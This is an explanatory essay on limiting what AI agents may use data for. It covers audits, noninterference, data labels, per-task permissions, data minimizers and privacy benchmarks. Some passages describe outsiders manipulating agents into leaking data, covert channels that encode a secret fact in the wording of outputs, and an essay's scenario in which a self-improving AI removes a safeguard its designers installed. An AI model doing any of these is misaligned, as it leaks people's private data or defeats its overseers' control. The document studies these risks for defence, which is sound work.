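Suppose the log shows that the network looked up a record, found that the visitor was a woman and showed ad 1. Audit reports a violation at the lookup, because looking up the record scores at most 6.3 in the merged process and not looking it up scores 7. If the network had to open the record anyway, Audit would report the violation at the choice of ad instead, because ad 1 scores 6 on average and ad 2 scores 7.

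Tschantz and colleagues prove that a reported agent departed from every optimal strategy for the merged process. But it may have done so because it used the forbidden fact, pursued another purpose, had a different model of the world from the auditor's, or planned badly. If Audit reports nothing and the bounds are exact, the agent complied in the behaviorist sense.

The auditor also needs a model of everything the agent could have done and how well each option would have served the purpose. This may be feasible for a bank that approves or refuses loans. In the 2012 tests with medical records, a model in which the doctor remembered the last two actions had 1,088 states, and an audit took at most 27 seconds. With three remembered actions, the model had 16,250 states and an audit took up to 70 minutes. Computers are faster now, but an assistant with access to someone's mailbox can be in vastly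 more states than these models had.

### Noninterference

Computer security already had a definition of information use, called noninterference, which computer scientists developed at the research institute SRI. According to SRI, one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first does can affect what the second later sees. In Tschantz and colleagues' version, a system has noninterference for a fact if changing only that fact in the system's observations never changes its actions. The loan agent would have noninterference for illness if replacing payments to a clinic with equal payments to a garage never changed its decisions.

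Tschantz and colleagues prove that every agent that complies in the cognitive sense has noninterference for the forbidden fact. The reverse isn't true. A network that shows ad 1 to everyone has noninterference for gender, but it isn't planning well for marketing, since ad 2 would score higher. Noninterference is therefore enough for someone who only wants to keep a fact from having any effect. The planning definition also requires the agent's actions to serve the purpose.

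The behaviorist definition doesn't guarantee noninterference. Suppose ad 2 comes in two equally good versions, 2a and 2b, and the network has to open each visitor's record before showing an ad. It shows 2a to women and 2b to men. Each log, taken alone, matches an optimal strategy for the merged process, because always showing 2a and always showing 2b are both optimal. The network therefore passes the audit for every visitor, even though it uses gender to choose which version to show.

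This doesn't improve its marketing, so in one sense the network hasn't used gender *for marketing*. It must have some other reason, such as revealing the visitor's gender to a third party who can see the ads but not the database. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the auditor ensure only one strategy is optimal, make looking up the record optional and penalized, or require the network to commit to a strategy before it learns the visitor's gender. The auditor can also compare the ads that women and men received.

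The loophole is much wider for a system that writes text. A choice between two equally good ads can convey one bit of information, while a choice among 1,024 equally good wordings of a letter can convey ten. A loan agent could in principle encode an applicant's diagnosis in the wording of a proper approval letter.

### Applying noninterference to language models

Tschantz and colleagues assumed that the auditor had no access to the agent's program, because the agent might be a doctor or an uncooperative company. But a bank that runs its own loan agent can submit the same application to it twice, changing only the clinic payments, and compare the decisions. It can't do that with a human loan officer, who would remember the first application.

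Language models complicate the comparison because they can give different answers to the same input. The bank would have to run each version many times and compare how often the agent approves each one. *PACE* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, states the property in probabilistic form: if two contexts differ only in a secret, no observer should be able to tell the resulting outgoing data apart by more than a small margin. *PACE* uses this as a yardstick and doesn't claim to achieve it. An agent's behaviour depends on its whole context, including the request, the results from its tools and any text an attacker has inserted, so auditing a tool's description can't cover every combination.

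Another approach is to build the property into the software that runs the agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a programming language in which data carry labels such as "secret" or "untrusted". The labels spread to whatever the program derives from the data, and the program can stop if a labelled result is about to go somewhere it shouldn't. The language guarantees that only inputs with the same label or a lower one can have influenced a result. This is stronger than testing pairs of applications, but labels can be too coarse for the loan agent. If the bank labels the whole statement "health", the monthly spending total gets the same label, and the agent can't use it. To avoid this, the bank would first have to separate the amounts from the payees' names.

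*Purpose IR* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's memory. It distinguishes what an agent may look at to complete a task from what it may keep afterwards, and uses the term "purpose noninterference" for a property of what is kept. In its evaluations, the method substantially reduced unauthorized retention, and the agents could still do their tasks. Under such a system, the loan agent could read the clinic payments to add up an applicant's spending but couldn't store information about the illness for the next application. That limit wouldn't stop the information from affecting the current decision.

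### How much does a fact add to control?

If an agent obeys a restriction perfectly, it loses whatever control the forbidden fact would have given it. Control theory has a result about how large that contribution can be. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, measure control by how far a controller reduces uncertainty about the state of a system, in bits. They prove that

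ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction achieved by a controller that observes the system before acting. ΔH_open^max is the largest reduction that a blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution of states. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the initial state X and the controller's choice C, or the number of bits one could learn about the state by seeing the choice. Each bit the controller gathers can therefore improve on the best blind result by at most one bit.

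Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* with a system that is in state 0 or 1. The controller can leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, the result is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever a blind controller does. A controller that sees the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the result is always 0. It gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of uncertainty.

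Information often adds less than the limit allows. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which a computer picks a five-bit string and the player guesses it. The computer outputs 00000 if the guess is right and the string it picked if the guess is wrong. The player wants to make the output as predictable as possible. The best blind guess lowers the uncertainty about the output from 5 bits to 4.94. Seeing one bit of the string before guessing lowers it only to 4.85, but seeing all five lowers it to zero.

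For purpose limitation, the inequality gives reason to expect that withholding information limits how precisely an agent can steer. If the bank's agent has no information about which applicants are ill, it can't systematically steer loans away from them. But the inequality doesn't bound the reward the agent can earn. In the advertising example, knowing a visitor's gender, which is one bit, raises the best score from 7 to 8.1. If every ad were worth 100 times as much, the same bit would raise it from 700 to 810. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from uncertainty to more general convex cost functions, but the value of a bit still isn't fixed.

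A few bits of information can also give someone a lot of control. The six-digit code to a bank account holds about 20 bits, yet whoever knows it can control everything in the account. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* argues that a single observed bit can unlock "arbitrarily many" bits of optimization if the world is already set up for it, as it is wherever there are locks. This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's inequality, because their blind controller may start from any distribution, including one in which the code happens to be known. Counting bits would therefore be a poor way to judge which facts are dangerous.

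### An ad that works on everyone

The other term in the inequality, the best blind result, can be large by itself. If the controller in the two-state example could force the state to 0, it would not need to look. Similarly, some methods of persuasion work on almost anyone.

Suppose the network adds a fourth ad, which falsely warns visitors that their email account will close unless they click. This ad is worth 12 for both women and men. Without the restriction on gender, the network's best plan is to show this ad immediately, for a score of 12, because looking up the record first would reduce the score to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. The best plan is the same with the restriction. The network satisfies the cognitive definition, the behaviorist definition and noninterference even though it deceives every visitor.

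The restriction has no effect on this ad because merging changes only the observations and their probabilities, not the actions or the reward function. To rule out the ad, the network would have to remove it from the set of actions or lower its reward, and both are limits on means. Otherwise, Audit will pass a network that shows the false warning and flag one that honestly shows ad 2. The false warning has a reward of 12 and ad 2 has a reward of 7, so the model treats showing ad 2 as a failure to pursue the purpose.

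## Withholding data the task does not need

An auditor needs either a model of everything an agent could have done or a large number of paired tests to find out whether the agent used a fact. Keeping the fact from the agent is usually easier. A bank that wants its loan agent to ignore illness could delete payees' names, which can reveal medical payments, before the agent sees the statement.

### Labels on data and on people

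Databases can withhold unneeded data through purpose-based access control. An administrator labels each kind of data with the purposes it may serve, such as "loan assessment" or "fraud investigation", and labels each job role with the purposes its holders may pursue. Anyone who requests data must state a purpose, and the database releases the data only if both labels include that purpose. A loan officer could open an applicant's statements to assess a loan, but a colleague in marketing could not.

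However, the database checks only the purpose people declare. A loan officer who enters "loan assessment" can read a neighbour's statement out of curiosity, or copy the figures into a spreadsheet for the insurance sales team. The spreadsheet has no label, so the database no longer protects the copied figures.

AI agents add to this problem because they combine many permitted steps. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step may be harmless on its own, but together they may leak confidential data. Access control can remove the agent's email tool, but in most systems it can't make permission to send an email depend on what the agent has just read. Kaptein and colleagues propose separate software that evaluates each step in light of all the earlier ones.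 Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control makes labels spread to whatever people or programs derive from the data, so a spreadsheet made from labelled data is labelled too. *The LLMbda Calculus* uses this approach, and Meta has a system of this kind called Policy Zones.

Meta had previously relied on access lists and on checks written into its code wherever a program handled restricted data. According to Meta (2024), engineers had to keep data for different purposes in separate datasets and audit the code often, which became unworkable once a single privacy requirement could span dozens of systems. Meta (2025) illustrates the replacement with records of when Messenger delivers messages:

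1. An engineer labels the records as messaging data. A central file lists the purposes for which programs may use anything with that label.
2. When a program reads the records, Policy Zones works out where the results will go.
3. The destination must have restrictions at least as strict as the source. A program that writes each user's daily message count to an unlabelled table breaks this rule.
4. The engineer labels the table, stops the flow or, if the results no longer contain anything sensitive, marks them as exempt.
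5. At first the system may only log violations. Once engineers have dealt with them, it blocks any new ones.

The labels also follow data into AI training. If engineers train a spam filter on delivery times, the messaging label applies to the training job and then to the finished model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to require that the model itself have a purpose attached, and the labels come close to doing this within one company.

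Meta checks tens of millions of data flows a day this way in its data warehouse. The system took years to integrate, and a complex requirement could occupy hundreds or even thousands of engineers. These are Meta's own accounts, and they don't include how many forbidden flows get through.

One difficulty is "label creep". By default, if a program handles any restricted data, its results become restricted, as do the results of any program that uses them, and so on, even if nothing sensitive remains. Meta therefore lets engineers stop the spread through a controlled process. A bank would need a similar process before its loan agent could use the spending total from a statement labelled "health".

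Policy Zones also controls which training jobs receive data, but not what a model learns from that data. A spam filter allowed to use delivery times can learn anything from them that reduces its errors, including who tends to be awake after midnight.

### Permissions that last for one request

A general-purpose assistant has no fixed job, so any standing permission broad enough to be useful will be too broad for most requests. Some designs therefore set new permissions for each request.

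In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, a gateway between the agent and its tools issues a certificate for each request. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the certificate allows the agent to read and summarize only those records, and the gateway hides the tools for exporting or deleting them. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway compares details such as dates, record numbers and amounts with the certificate. It may then reject the call, ask the user to clarify, prepare a draft for approval or allow the call. The gateway bases the certificate only on the user's own message, so text in an attachment can't widen it. The certificate also can't grant a permission that the agent didn't already have.

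Zhu and Wang, who designed the system, tested it with three open-weight language models that wrote the certificates and chose the actions. In 198 trials where the request was ambiguous or something pushed the agent to exceed it, the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts but carried out none of them. The loss of usefulness was severe, as the agent never finished a task without human review in 108 trials with harmless requests. It produced a draft for approval in 36 of those trials and failed in 67 because the model had written a malformed tool call.

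The certificates are probably not the main cause of those failures. In a separate test with scripted actions instead of a language model, the system completed 44 of 102 harmless tasks without review, whether or not it used certificates. The models' main difficulty was precision. They identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time but the exact records or other resources only 18% to 58% of the time. In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the certificate's limits, for example on an amount, were missing or too weak. Zhu and Wang applied stricter checks to the recorded trials, which eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but also 21 of the 36 useful ones. More capable models might write better certificates.

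*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a similar design called Conseca, in which a language model writes a policy for each task and an ordinary program enforces it. For example, if Alice asks her agent to answer urgent emails from work, the policy lets the agent send messages only from her account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting anything. Each rule comes with a written reason that a person can check.

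Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files, and averaged the results of five runs.

| Policy | Tasks completed (of 20) | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The inappropriate action was forwarding certain emails to an employee when the user had asked for a different task, such as sorting the inbox. Conseca blocked it in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to do what urgent emails requested. Some tasks failed because the policy forbade a step that wasn't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent couldn't find another way. The test is small, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call its results preliminary.

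These designs mainly control tool calls, and a permitted call can still return more than the task needs. If the policy lets an assistant search the whole mailbox for payslips, the search can return the sister's messages about her divorce. A policy that allowed only messages from the employer would exclude them, but whoever writes the policy would have to know the employer's address.

### A filter in front of the agent

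*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design that filters the data itself. A language model called a minimizer reads the user's task and all the user's stored information, and passes on only what the task needs. A separate model uses this subset to deal with outside parties such as a restaurant, clinic or recruiter. The minimizer never sees what these parties write, so they can't manipulate it into releasing more. If they ask for something it has withheld, the agent can ask the user for permission to share it.

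The researchers invented 20 people with 26 facts about each, and had agents answer questions about them during tasks such as booking a table. With access to everything, an agent based on Google's Gemini Ultra gave 98.9% of the facts that were appropriate to share and withheld 94.4% of those that weren't. With the minimizer, it gave 88.7% and withheld 97.2%, which is a large loss of usefulness for a gain of about three points in privacy. The gain was much larger when outsiders tried to manipulate the agent. It then withheld only 45.2% of the inappropriate facts with full access, but 96.7% with the minimizer. The loss of usefulness also varied by model, and GPT-4 lost less than one point on ordinary questions.

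Gemini Ultra had also labeled which facts were appropriate, so its scores are probably too high. Some of the labels were odd, such as one that marked an applicant's holiday preferences as appropriate for a recruiter to ask about.

A broad purpose weakens an automatic filter for the same reason that "marketing purposes" weakens a privacy policy. In another test, the researchers replaced the full description of each task with its general area, so a minimizer preparing for a conversation about which film to watch tonight knew only that the task was a recommendation. The share of private facts withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6% on average, and from 95.7% to 50% for the film task.

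### The norms of a setting

AirGapAgent takes its idea of an appropriate disclosure from contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its social setting, so no fact is private or public in itself. For example, when a patient tells a doctor about a cancer diagnosis, the doctor may pass it to a specialist in confidence. If the diagnosis reaches the patient's bank, that flow violates the norms of the clinic, even if nobody stole the information.

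Contextual integrity could protect the sister better than a stated purpose does. Her messages may well help the assistant serve the user, but she wrote them in confidence to a relative, and passing them to a loan adviser would break that confidence. But people often disagree about what the privacy norms are. Bagdasarian and colleagues consider defining them an open problem, and instead gave their agents simple instructions, such as to share whatever the goal requires.

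Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, tested whether agents leave out irrelevant private information while they work. They gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and a site for software developers. Each task came with an email thread, chat or document that mixed useful and irrelevant information. One agent, asked to comment on a colleague's code, also told everyone about another colleague's upcoming absence. The table shows how an agent based on GPT-4o performed with different safeguards when it read web pages as text.

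| Safeguard | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 35.4% |
| Filter the data beforehand | 39.0% | 15.9% |
| Check the output afterwards | 37.4% | 15.4% |
| Privacy instructions with worked examples | 39.8% | 8.1% |

The instructions did better than the filter here, probably in part because the material was running text, which is harder to filter than AirGapAgent's list of 26 facts. Nobody in these tests was trying to manipulate the agent either, and AirGapAgent's filter helped most against manipulation. An instruction makes a leak less likely but can't prevent one. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that telling agents to use as little data as possible lowered their success rate and only partly reduced disclosure while they could still access more sensitive sources.

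The more an assistant remembers about a user, the more it can leak. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten fictional users with an average of 147 remembered facts each. Models wrote messages for these users in about 45 settings, such as asking a loan officer for a bank loan. GPT-5 had labelled the facts as necessary or inappropriate for each setting while playing three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers counted only the labels on which all three agreed.

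When GPT-5 itself took the test, it had revealed 0.1% of the facts in a setting where they didn't belong after one task, and 9.6% after 40 tasks. Running every task five times raised the figure to 25.1%. The figure rises because a fact counts as leaked after a single slip. If a model reveals a fact with probability p on each occasion, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in n occasions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, five runs of 40 tasks give an 87% chance of a leak.

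GPT-5 also included only 56.6% of the facts the tasks needed. GPT-4o leaked less (14.8%) but included just 44% of the needed facts. The open-weight model Qwen-3 32B included 57.6% and leaked 69.1%. The models were better at choosing a topic than at choosing details within it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 gave most of the necessary financial facts but added others the office did not need. Asking the models to be careful about privacy made them share nearly everything or nearly nothing.

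Developers have released much stronger models since these tests, so the rates are probably out of date. But training an assistant to be more helpful may make this problem worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned for helpfulness could volunteer remembered details where they didn't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

Both benchmarks measure what an agent tells other people, which is only part of what purpose limitation would restrict. A loan agent that noticed the cancer clinic, marked the applicant down for it and wrote a refusal without mentioning illness would pass both.

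### Something has to read the data

Usually something has to read the data to decide what to withhold. AirGapAgent's minimizer has access to far more data than the agent that receives its output. To remove a cancer clinic from a bank statement, a minimizer has to identify the payee as a clinic. The bank has then moved the sensitive reading from one model to another, and under data protection law a reading by either model counts as processing the applicant's health data.

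Using a separate minimizer can still be worthwhile, because its job is much smaller. It needs no tools, no memory of earlier applicants and no contact with outsiders. The bank can restrict its output to a form with a few numbers, such as income, rent and total spending, which leaves little room for other information. An auditor can compare the statement with the form, which is much easier than working out what influenced a decision.

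If the bank trained the minimizer by rewarding it whenever the loan agent predicted repayment well, the minimizer would learn to pass on signs of illness, perhaps by rounding some applicants' spending up. The bank would need to train it on a different target, such as agreement with human reviewers about which facts belong on the form.

Some tasks don't require a model to read all the data. An ordinary program can add up the payments on a statement without interpreting the payees' names, as long as the bank knows in advance what it wants and the data arrive in a standard format. Conseca's policy writer doesn't read the contents of emails and relies instead on information that the developer trusts, such as file names and addresses. This protects it from misleading messages, but Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it can't predict which actions to allow if the user says to carry out the tasks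 in a manager's email, because only the email lists those tasks.

A minimizer can also withhold too much, and the agent may be unable to tell, like the Australian minister whose summary left out the true location of a uranium deposit. To address this, AirGapAgent refers unexpected requests to the user, such as a doctor's question about habits that the task didn't mention. That works for occasional requests, but Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large number of agents would ask for more approvals than people could meaningfully review.

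### How much context does good help need?

In *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents*, Frischmann and Schneier (2026) argue that the law should make withholding data the default. An AI company could collect and use only the data strictly necessary for a task that the user has specified and authorized, unless the user had given demonstrably informed consent to more. They point out that agents keep data across many tasks, hand work to other agents and could use what they know to manipulate people. Authorizing each task is a nuisance, but they welcome it because it stops an agent from looking for things to do on its own. Thieves also can't steal data that a company doesn't hold. Law firms, hospitals and banks already insist on such limits when they use agents, whereas companies urge consumers to hand over everything.

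They present the opposing view as a sales pitch, in which technology conveniently manages everything in a person's life, including things the person never asked for. A more serious version is that people often don't know which facts bear on their request, which is partly why they want help. A minimizer told to "find a cheaper loan" would probably remove the sister's messages, so the user would never get the advice to borrow less. Broad context can also improve safety. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that a policy writer would ideally see everything when deciding which actions are appropriate. They restrict what it sees only because some of that material could mislead it.

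In the tests of Conseca, AirGapAgent and AgentDAM, withholding data or restricting actions usually reduced usefulness by about ten percentage points or less. That loss is tolerable for many purposes, though each test scored the agent on a definite task, so none could measure the loss of good advice that nobody had requested. But broad access doesn't guarantee that an agent will use the data well. The models in CIMemories had each user's whole profile and still left out around half of what the tasks needed.

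The case for withholding data from the loan agent is strong, because the bank knows what the decision is for and the applicant suffers much of the harm if irrelevant facts influence it. But a personal assistant's user may reasonably prefer better advice to more privacy, and Frischmann and Schneier's exception for informed consent would allow that choice. The user can't consent on behalf of the sister, though, and an assistant that reads the user's half of their conversation will learn a good deal about what she said.

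## Whether excluded facts can be inferred back

If the bank deletes payees' names from a statement, the loan agent can no longer see that an applicant paid a cancer clinic. It can still see a salary that drops to the level of sick pay, equal payments three weeks apart and fewer small purchases at weekends. Each of these may be a proxy, a permitted fact that is correlated with an excluded one and can stand in for it. None proves much alone, since people also take unpaid leave or pay a cleaner every three weeks.

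### How weak signals combine

Suppose each signal correctly indicates whether an applicant is ill 60% of the time, and the signals err independently. If the agent goes with the majority of 11 signals, its chance of being right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75, summing from k = 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k signals are right. With 101 signals, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

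These figures are less alarming when the excluded fact is rare. If 5% of applicants are ill, an applicant whom most of the 11 signals mark as ill has only a 14% chance of being ill. With 101 signals, the chance is about 70%. But even a 14% chance is nearly three times the average, which may be enough for the agent to refuse an applicant it would otherwise have narrowly approved.

Real signals are also rarely independent. An applicant on sick pay will probably spend less at weekends because their income is lower, so the drop in spending adds little to the evidence from the sick pay. If all 101 signals were copies of one, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. A statement with hundreds of payments therefore contains far fewer separate clues than payments.

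Deleting the proxies also removes information, much of which has legitimate uses. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system learns that people in a certain postcode often default, but the postcode also correlates with racial origin. The paper cites Barocas and Selbst's argument that criteria relevant to a decision can also be reliable proxies, so removing them makes decisions less accurate. A drop in salary is one such proxy, because a lender needs to consider it when assessing a loan.

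Whether a fact is a proxy can also depend on what the reasoner already knows. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines a proxy logically, as a fact that lets someone deduce a protected fact when added to background knowledge that wasn't enough to deduce it before. If the background knowledge doesn't mention the protected fact, there are no proxies for it. Payments three weeks apart would then suggest cancer only to a reasoner that knows how doctors schedule chemotherapy. That information is available to a general-purpose language model but not to a small statistical model trained only on loans. But the small model can still learn that such payments precede missed instalments, so the applicant may be refused the loan either way.

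### Finding proxy use inside a model

Banning every input that correlates with illness would leave the agent with almost no inputs. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) proposes a narrower rule. It allows that a company with detailed data could infer protected facts, and requires only that the company's system "simulate ignorance" of them when making decisions.

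Under one definition, a program makes proxy use of an excluded fact if one of its intermediate results is strongly associated with that fact and influences the program's output.

The main example comes from Target, an American retailer that used customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant. A program makes proxy use of pregnancy if it checks whether someone bought two products typical of pregnancy and then shows them advertisements for baby goods. A program that picks its audience using a combination of products unrelated to pregnancy does not, even though it reads the same purchase history.

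A third program shows the same advertisements to pregnant customers and to non-pregnant customers who never look at advertisements. Its output no longer correlates with pregnancy, but it still checks for the two telltale products and acts on the result. An auditor who knew only which customers received the advertisements might miss this, so Datta and colleagues examine the program itself. The paired tests for noninterference have a similar weakness, because an auditor who changes only the clinic payments leaves the sick pay in place.

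To measure association between an intermediate result U and an excluded fact Z, they use

d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U | Z) + H(Z | U)] / H(U, Z).

Here H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about U and Z together, in bits, and H(U | Z) is the uncertainty about U that remains once Z is known. The measure is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It depends on how well each predicts the other, so that a whole purchase history doesn't count as a proxy for every fact that someone could extract from it. Influence is the probability that the output changes when U is replaced by its value for another randomly chosen person.

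In an invented example, 10 of 100 loan applicants are ill. The loan agent uses dates and amounts to calculate a flag, which it sets for ten people, eight of whom are ill. The association is only 0.38, even though the flag is right about 96 of the 100 people. If changing the flag would change the decision for half of the flagged applicants and half of the unflagged ones, its influence is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09. An auditor has to choose thresholds for both association and influence.

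Datta and colleagues' software checks every part of a model, such as each branch of a decision tree, and reports those that exceed both thresholds. A person then judges whether each use is appropriate. If a use is inappropriate, the software replaces that part, or something close to it, with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

One experiment tested a model that predicted whether people had high incomes, using about 48,000 records from US census data. The data left out marital status, but the model used relationship status as a strong proxy for it. When the researchers removed that field and retrained the model, it combined age, sex and investment losses into a new proxy. Removing all three fields would have risked a larger loss of accuracy than repairing the model, which left most of its decision tree unchanged.

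Other cases show why a person has to make the final judgment. A model that predicted poor school grades used short study time, a proxy for drinking alcohol. Datta and colleagues considered this appropriate because study time clearly matters for grades. They were more concerned about a model for contraceptive advertising in Indonesia that used low education as a proxy for religion.

The researchers also planted an artificial proxy at random positions in a model. The software found it every time, and repairing the model reduced its accuracy in proportion to the proxy's influence. But the method can miss many weak proxies whose influence is large only in combination, as in the arithmetic with 101 signals. It also requires data on the excluded fact, so an auditor would need to know which applicants were ill. The method was designed for models such as decision trees, and Datta and colleagues say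 a deep neural network written in this form would be prohibitively large.

A more recent method from lending looks for facts that reveal a lot about a few people. A payment to a rare-disease charity says nothing about most applicants, so its average association with illness is tiny, but it may identify the handful who made one. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, flags an input if, within any reasonably large range of its values, the protected group's share reaches

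T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence that counts as too revealing. If 5% of applicants are ill and B is 19, the threshold is 50%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be unfair to small groups. It would demand evidence of strength 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart but writes in a personal capacity, also proposes adjusting a revealing input instead of deleting it. For example, a long credit history reveals an applicant's age, so a lender could cap the recorded length at a set number of years. Sharma automates such adjustments and reports that, on synthetic and public data, the adjusted inputs revealed less than the originals and still gave better predictions than deletion did. The method treats one input at a time, so several adjusted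 inputs may together still reveal an applicant's group.

### Models that learn more than their task requires

A model can also learn an excluded attribute that doesn't help with its task. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained small neural networks on simple tasks and tested whether a second network could recover another attribute from the first one's internal representation of each case. In most of their tests, the attribute was only weakly correlated with the right answer. They then repeated the tests on networks trained to hide the attribute, a technique they call censoring.

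| Task | Attribute recovered | Guessing | No censoring | With censoring | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality risk from medical records | Age group | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 84.3% to 80.2% |
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 90.4% to 90.2% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Exact type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 91.4% to 90.8% |
| Age from a tweet | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 76.2% to 58.0% |

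Censoring worked fairly well for scenes, but for tweets it reduced accuracy by 18 points and hid very little. Networks trained to recognize gender on faces of only one race still revealed race about 61% to 62% of the time when tested on faces of four races. No known method could censor an attribute that did not vary in the training data.

Song and Shmatikov concluded that nobody can list everything a trained model has learned, so an organization can't disclose it or ask for consent to it, and regulators can't treat learning itself as a purpose. That seems right, but learning an attribute is different from using it. The gender classifier may carry information about race without its answers depending on race, in which case it meets Datta and colleagues' first condition but not their second.

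Language models don't need special training to make such inferences. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave several models the comments of real Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. At best, the first guess was correct 85% of the time and one of the first three was correct 95% of the time, at a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Removing identifying details with standard anonymization software did not prevent the models from inferring these traits.

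Those models are now old, and later systems can infer more. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that identified pseudonymous Hacker News users from their posts with high precision, a task that would take a dedicated human investigator hours. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) report in *Hidden Signals in Language* that even basic classifiers could often guess attributes such as gender or country of origin from Reddit comments better than chance. The signals are therefore in the text itself, and more capable systems will find more of them.

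*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) applies something close to purpose limitation to a user's text by suppressing personal evidence that the request doesn't need. It tests this by having a language model act as a determined profiler on the text before and after suppression. This is a better test than searching for names because the profiler can combine hints from the whole text. Protecting a single message is still easier than protecting a series of them, since leaks of personal attributes can accumulate over repeated interactions, according to research cited in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026).

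### Epistemic exclusion

All these inferences depend on information the model already has, so a more radical design would limit that information. An epistemic exclusion is a hypothetical limit that prevents an AI from modeling some part of reality, or allows it to do so only crudely. For example, a designer might want an AI that doesn't model its programmers' minds in detail, so that it can't work out how to manipulate them.

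Excluding a fact is difficult because most facts are connected to many others. Suppose an AI has to predict everything except the contents of someone's basement. The owner's electricity bill, shopping and trips to the tip all depend partly on what is down there. If the AI is scored on predicting them, it may build something that functions as a model of the basement, even if it isn't officially one.

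Mathematical facts are even harder to exclude. Imagine an excellent mathematician that must never know whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so a rule taught in schools shows that it is divisible by 9. Multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) also shows that it isn't prime. The mathematician would have to forget the rule whenever it saw 333, and avoid that multiplication and many other routes to the answer. The basement can stay uncertain if the outside evidence is weak, but anyone who can do arithmetic can work out whether 333 is prime.

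Nobody has a method for building an exclusion that an AI would keep if it could redesign itself. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that such a system would probably remove it. The essay imagines an AI with one small task and a block against thinking about distant superintelligences, which might otherwise influence it through its reasoning about what they want. As the AI improves itself, it notices that its thinking keeps failing when it approaches this subject. The most likely explanation is that its designers installed the block to protect it, but a hostile superintelligence could have installed the same block to hide its interference. Because the AI cares about its designers, it feels obliged to check which is true, and it can do so only by removing the block.

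The essay acknowledges that this is a single scenario with obvious objections. The AI must be able to change its own design, and it must take the possibility of sabotage seriously enough to override a safeguard. A system that accepted correction from its designers might ask them about the block instead. Still, any exclusion that leaves the AI with a motive to investigate has a real weakness, because an AI that wants accurate predictions has a reason to look into whatever is making them worse.

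### Filtering what a model learns from

Developers can also leave the excluded facts out of a model's training data, so that there is no block for it to find. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with harmless stand-in questions. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program looked for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the main training set.
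2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which ones to keep.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged, which was 8.4% of the main set. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from scratch. The models trained on the filtered data did poorly on the stand-in questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

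The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to hostile retraining for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually failed after a few dozen to a few hundred. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) improved on filtering by also actively suppressing the unwanted knowledge during training. In tests on medical knowledge, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining text to regain the knowledge as one that had only been filtered.

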